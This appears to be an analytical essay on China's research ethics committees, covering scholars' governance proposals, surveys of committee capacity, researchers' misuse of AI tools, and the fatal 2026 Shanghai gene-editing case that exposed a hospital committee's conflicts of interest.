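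In 2021 Li Zhengfeng and Li Qiufu published an article in *China Soft Science* (中国软科学) on the history and institutional innovations of American ethics committees, which neither of Li Zhengfeng's 2024 texts cites. In 2022 the two of them and Zhang Hui published another in *Chinese Public Administration* (中国行政管理) on a new view of development in ethics governance. Wang Shuo and colleagues cite the 2022 article as a study of the ideas behind governance. They also complain that most of the Chinese literature is philosophical and may overlook practical conflicts. In their own article they name more of those conflicts but get no further on how to organize a committee.

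### What Li asks of researchers and universities

Some misconduct never comes before an ethics committee because it happens while researchers are writing papers or analyzing data. Li addresses this misconduct in *强化科研伦理规范 防止AI技术滥用*, an article on the misuse of AI in research that doesn't mention ethics committees. A reporter wrote the article from Li's keynote speech at a forum on science and technology ethics, and China Science Daily published it on February 6, 2025.

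Li worries about plagiarism, fabricated data and fake papers that are hard to remove once they enter academic databases. He cites a 2023 survey by the journal *Nature* in which 68 percent of 1,600 researchers said AI would make plagiarism easier and harder to detect. He also thinks responsibility is becoming less clear. Scientists used to be solely responsible for the knowledge they produced, but their contribution may become difficult to separate from the AI tool's.

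Li asks researchers to be both skilled in using AI and literate in ethics. For universities, he points to European principles under which they train staff and students, adapt their assessments, support equal access to AI tools and protect academic integrity. He also wants better software for detecting AI-generated text and closer monitoring for ghostwriting and faked data, but he gives no evidence that detection software is reliable enough to support an accusation.

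Li describes the use of AI in research as a long "social experiment." His model is Harvard, which gave staff and students access to AI and kept the right to change its policy as the technology developed. He adds that no single ethical principle can solve every current problem, so people with different ethical positions have to consult those affected. This is agile governance applied to a whole university, and it is quite different from the universal principles of the year before. It could also involve the ethics committee, because a university that systematically studied its students' use of AI would be doing research on people and would need the committee's approval.

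Others had already written more specific rules. In September 2024, the research ethics committee of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told staff and students to declare the name and version of any AI tool they used, and when and how they used it. It opposed presenting AI-generated data as experimental data and using AI to write peer reviews. These instructions are easier to follow, and mostly easier to check, than a general request for ethical literacy. In July 2026, Xinhua reported that the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences had unveiled an academic ethics review committee and issued trial rules on AI-assisted research at the same forum.

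## Do China's ethics committees have the capacity, independence and accountability they need?

Li and Liu Yaoyao ask for greater review capacity but give no figures on committees' current capacity. Xia Ting, Wang Liqi and Ge Haitao (2026) provide some in *创新主体科技伦理治理能力建设*, based on a survey of institutions that had held national research projects in biomedicine and population health since 2016. Someone responsible for ethics review answered for each institution between May and July 2024, about half a year after the 2023 Measures took effect. After removing duplicates and organizations outside fields such as medicine, the life sciences and AI, they kept 313 of 386 replies.

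### Most companies have no committee

| Type of organization | Surveyed | Have a committee | Have one with at least seven members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals and other medical institutions | 53 | 53 (100%) | 53 (100%) |
| Universities | 99 | 86 (86.9%) | 76 (76.8%) |
| Research institutes | 72 | 56 (77.8%) | 47 (65.3%) |
| Companies | 89 | 17 (19.1%) | 4 (4.5%) |

The last column includes only committees with at least the seven members that the 2023 Measures require. Just four of the 89 companies had such a committee.

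These figures probably make ethics review across China look better than it is, because institutions that have won national biomedical projects are likely to know more about ethics review than most, and respondents were describing their own workplaces. Some answers look generous. For example, 67 companies said they had a way of monitoring ethical risk, but at least 50 of them must rely on someone other than an ethics committee to do it.

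The gap between companies and hospitals may matter less than it seems, because a drug company that tests a product in a hospital can rely on the hospital's committee, and the Measures let institutions commission a review from outside. Xia and colleagues don't count how many companies used outside committees, but they report that only 52.8 percent of companies had any internal rules on research ethics, compared with 94.9 percent of universities. An outside committee can't easily make up for that, because somebody in the company still has to notice that a project needs review.

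Xia and colleagues also found too few members from ethics, law and sociology on the committees of universities, institutes and companies. This supports Li and Liu's proposal for review groups that balance the sciences and the humanities, although the survey article cites Li and Liu's commentary only as background and does not test its proposals. Most of the companies have no committee, however, so they would need to set one up before they could balance its membership.

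Li and Liu also want training that helps people and institutions make ethical decisions. According to the survey, 82.4 percent of the organizations had already held training, mostly lectures, publicity and the study of official documents. All four types of organization lacked practical exercises such as mock reviews. More of the same training would therefore add little, and new committee members would learn more from arguing over a difficult application.

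For *Ethical Governance in Chinese Universities*, Li Dan, a researcher at Central South University and the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, studied 42 universities in the Double First-Class program, the state's scheme for building world-class universities. The study used searches of Baidu, Bing and the universities' own websites, along with their faculties' web pages. All 42 universities had a research ethics committee, but only 12, or 28.6 percent, explicitly required review outside medicine. At those 12, the non-medical committees covered only human experiments and quantitative studies.

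A university may require review without announcing it online, so the true number could be higher. The study is undated, but its data probably predate the 2023 Measures, because it describes China as having no registration system for ethics committees. Still, these are some of China's leading universities, and many of the problems Li Zhengfeng worries about, such as opaque AI systems, arise outside medicine.

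Software could relieve committees of some routine work. In Zhang's article on AI and medical ethics, Liu Yao, who heads the research office at a University of Science and Technology of China hospital, says AI agents can check applications for missing or inconsistent information, such as a research plan that calls for 20 participants when the consent form mentions 200. Liu Yao would still have the committee weigh the risks and benefits. Such a tool would save a busy hospital committee time but do little for a company with no ethicist.

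### A committee inside the institution it judges

Even an expert committee is of little use if it can't reject a powerful colleague's project. The institution that sets up, staffs and pays for the committee also gains grants, publications and prestige from the projects under review. Even if nobody tells members how to vote, they can be swayed by knowing that a colleague whose project they reject may later influence their promotion.

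The fatal gene-editing treatment at Xinhua Hospital in Shanghai, which Qi Zhi discussed, shows how badly review inside an institution can fail. *A couple paid more than $800,000 for a gene-editing therapy* (Borrell, 2026) made the case public on July 23, 2026, after an investigation by *Science* and Retraction Watch, a website that tracks problems in published research. The girl who died had Snijders Blok-Campeau syndrome, a rare disorder that delays development but is not usually life-threatening. Qiu Zilong, a neuroscientist at Shanghai Jiao Tong University's medical school, led the work on the treatment, which was meant to correct the single wrong letter in her DNA. Her parents contributed $860,000.

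At the time, the hospital did not need approval from national regulators, so its own reviewers were the main safeguard. Seven experts who examined the details for the investigation worried that the team had overlooked warning signs in animals and played down the risks to the parents. One of them, the gene-therapy researcher Steven Gray, told Borrell, "This shouldn't have gone to trial."

In August 2026, the bioethicist Qiu Renzong wrote in *The M Case* that the hospital's committee, which had not waited for the toxicity report on the monkeys, looked like a rubber stamp. The official inquiry's findings, which CCTV News published in *上海公布“交大医学院基因编辑研究事件”调查结果* (2026), are more troubling. The committee found the evidence on toxicity and safety too thin and asked the researchers for more, but approved the study even though they didn't provide it.

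So the committee knew enough to ask the right question, but it did not insist on an answer. The inquiry does not explain why, but it does show that the reviewers were close to the people they reviewed. The committee's chair was a vice-president of the hospital, and the leader of the clinical study ran the hospital's research department. Another hospital employee, who was first author on the team's paper in *Nature*, had accepted 900,000 yuan and expensive liquor from the girl's family. None of this proves that anyone put pressure on the committee, but a senior hospital manager should not chair the body that decides whether the hospital's own research may go ahead.

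Checks outside the committee also failed. When the monkey report arrived in February 2025, Qiu Zilong's team did not promptly pass the results to the leader of the clinical study. The hospital's scientific review, which is separate from ethics review, had also not assessed the plan's safety properly. Yang Jing and Chen Yongchuan (2026), in *科学性审查与伦理审查*, argue that hospitals struggle to carry out the rules because the line between the two reviews is unclear. When it is unclear, each group of reviewers can assume that the other has checked the toxicity data.

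Hospital research falls under separate medical rules, so the case is not a direct test of the 2023 Measures. Qi Zhi notes that the medical rules on ethics review require committees to weigh risks and benefits independently and institutions to keep conflicts of interest out of the decision, but adds that it is very hard in practice for an institution's own committee to restrain a leading researcher. The 2023 Measures rely on the same kind of committee. Their extra safeguard, expert re-examination, would not have applied to this project, because the high-risk list covers gene editing in embryos and germ cells but not in a child's brain.

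China has since added an outside check. The medical news outlet Yixuejie (2026) reports in *首例脑部基因编辑试验与一名6岁女孩之死* that a State Council regulation, in force since May 1, 2026, requires researchers to file high-risk new biomedical techniques with the national authorities. How much this helps depends on whether officials examine the safety evidence or only record the filing.

Li's proposals barely address this problem. A better mix of disciplines might have given the committee a member more willing to object, but ignorance was not its main failing. His idea of committees as boundary organizations doesn't deal with pressure from the hospital's own management. The case also weakens his account of what a committee can stop, because the power to withhold approval doesn't protect anyone if the committee is afraid to use it.

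But committees can also refuse too many studies. *6岁女童治疗后去世，中国基因治疗必须回答的三个问题* (Shenlanguan, 2026) describes two opposite faults in Chinese hospitals. Some committees defer to experts because of their standing, while others set standards so high that many clinician-led studies can't start. Greater independence from management would help with the first fault but not necessarily the second, because even an independent committee has good reason to refuse studies if it is blamed for deaths and gets no credit for cures.

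One case can't show how common such failures are either. Qiu Renzong believes similar incidents may be hidden at other institutions, but he names none.

### Who checks the committee?

Two days after the girl died, the hospital's committee met, attributed her death to the treatment and called for the study to end. The public did not learn of this for almost 16 months. Shenlanguan noted that the American registry ClinicalTrials.gov still listed the trial as recruiting in late July 2026. By then, the authorities had fined the hospital about 24,000 yuan, less than 0.5% of what the family had paid toward the research.

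The penalties became much heavier after the case became public. In November 2026, the inquiry announced that Qiu Zilong and the paper's first author were dismissed and barred from state research projects for five years. The head of the committee's office lost that post and was demoted one grade, and the committee's chair received a serious warning from the Party. This supports Li's view that ethical norms are no longer entirely soft constraints. But the girl's parents and a group of journalists had to expose the case first, and a review system shouldn't depend on that.

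Zhao Jingwu, a legal scholar at Beihang University in Beijing, sees a more basic weakness in ethics review. In *人工智能科技伦理审查制度的体系化建构* (2025), Zhao argues that the review of AI research is often a formality because nobody has settled what it is for, which leaves its scope, standards and procedures vague. Review rests on social norms that are not legally binding, so Zhao regards its result as a moral judgment on whether a use of technology is reasonable. Zhao thinks authorities should consider that judgment together with a separate assessment of safety risks when deciding what to do about a project.

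Zhao would require institutions to set up review committees only if their work involves sensitive fields. He would apply review to new uses of AI, to projects with unusually serious ethical risks and, apparently, to the work of large "gatekeeper" technology companies. He also doubts that legal liability alone can stop review from becoming a formality.

Zhao's proposal is less radical than it sounds, because the 2023 Measures already require committees only in sensitive fields. The Measures require review of a much wider range of projects, and Zhao's narrower list would change that requirement more.

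The survey by Xia and colleagues partly supports Zhao. Thirteen of the 17 company committees were too small to be legal, so forcing the other 72 companies to create committees would probably produce many that exist only on paper. Zhao's explanation for empty review is less convincing. The committee at Xinhua Hospital had a clear purpose, to protect a patient from unreasonable risk, but it still approved the study without the evidence it had asked for. A clearer purpose would not have removed the conflict of interest.

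There is also a good case for the wider duty. Zhou and colleagues welcome the 2023 Measures for making clear which institutions are responsible and for bringing many more fields under review. If only sensitive work needed review, researchers would have to identify the sensitive cases themselves, and those in a hurry would have a reason to overlook them. Li's argument that ethical problems now arise in basic research also supports the wider duty, since a project may look harmless at that stage. Li Dan adds that education and social science researchers also study people, who deserve protection whatever the discipline.

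It would probably be better to require a wide range of organizations to have their risky projects reviewed, but fewer of them to run their own committees. The 2026 AI Measures make this more practical, because small companies can take their projects to a service center. But the centers will need enough qualified staff, and there is no evidence yet on how well they review projects.

### Can review keep up with the technology?

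Ma Jie criticizes review for being too static. Committees inherited their methods from biomedical research, and Ma argues that they often reduce ethical principles to a checklist and apply it once. She gives the example of a dataset with people's names removed. It may pass review, but someone could later identify those people by combining it with other data.

She proposes repeating the judgment throughout a technology's life. A committee would forecast risks during development, monitor them in use, and look back after a major incident or once the technology has matured. A new review would start automatically if an important indicator crossed a preset limit. The committee would keep a traceable record of the arguments, the conflicts between values and the reasons for its decision, and publish as much as privacy and trade secrets allow. Independent reviews and cross-checks would keep technical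 experts or interested parties from dominating.

Ma comes closer than Li and Liu to offering a working procedure for agile governance. Her criticism of one-off review fits older practice better than the 2023 Measures, which already require follow-up reviews, usually once a year. But a yearly review would have come too late for the girl in Shanghai, who received the treatment less than three months after the committee approved it. A rule that reopened the approval as soon as the monkey report arrived might have saved her, if someone had sent the report to the committee. The laboratory that runs the safety tests could be required to report serious findings directly to the committee.

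Ma reports no trial of her system, and running it would take a lot of work. A committee that can barely find seven members will struggle to monitor every approved project. Reflective equilibrium also makes committees harder to hold to account, because a committee could excuse a bad decision by saying that its principles had changed. The written record she proposes is the best protection against this, but only if someone outside the institution reads it.
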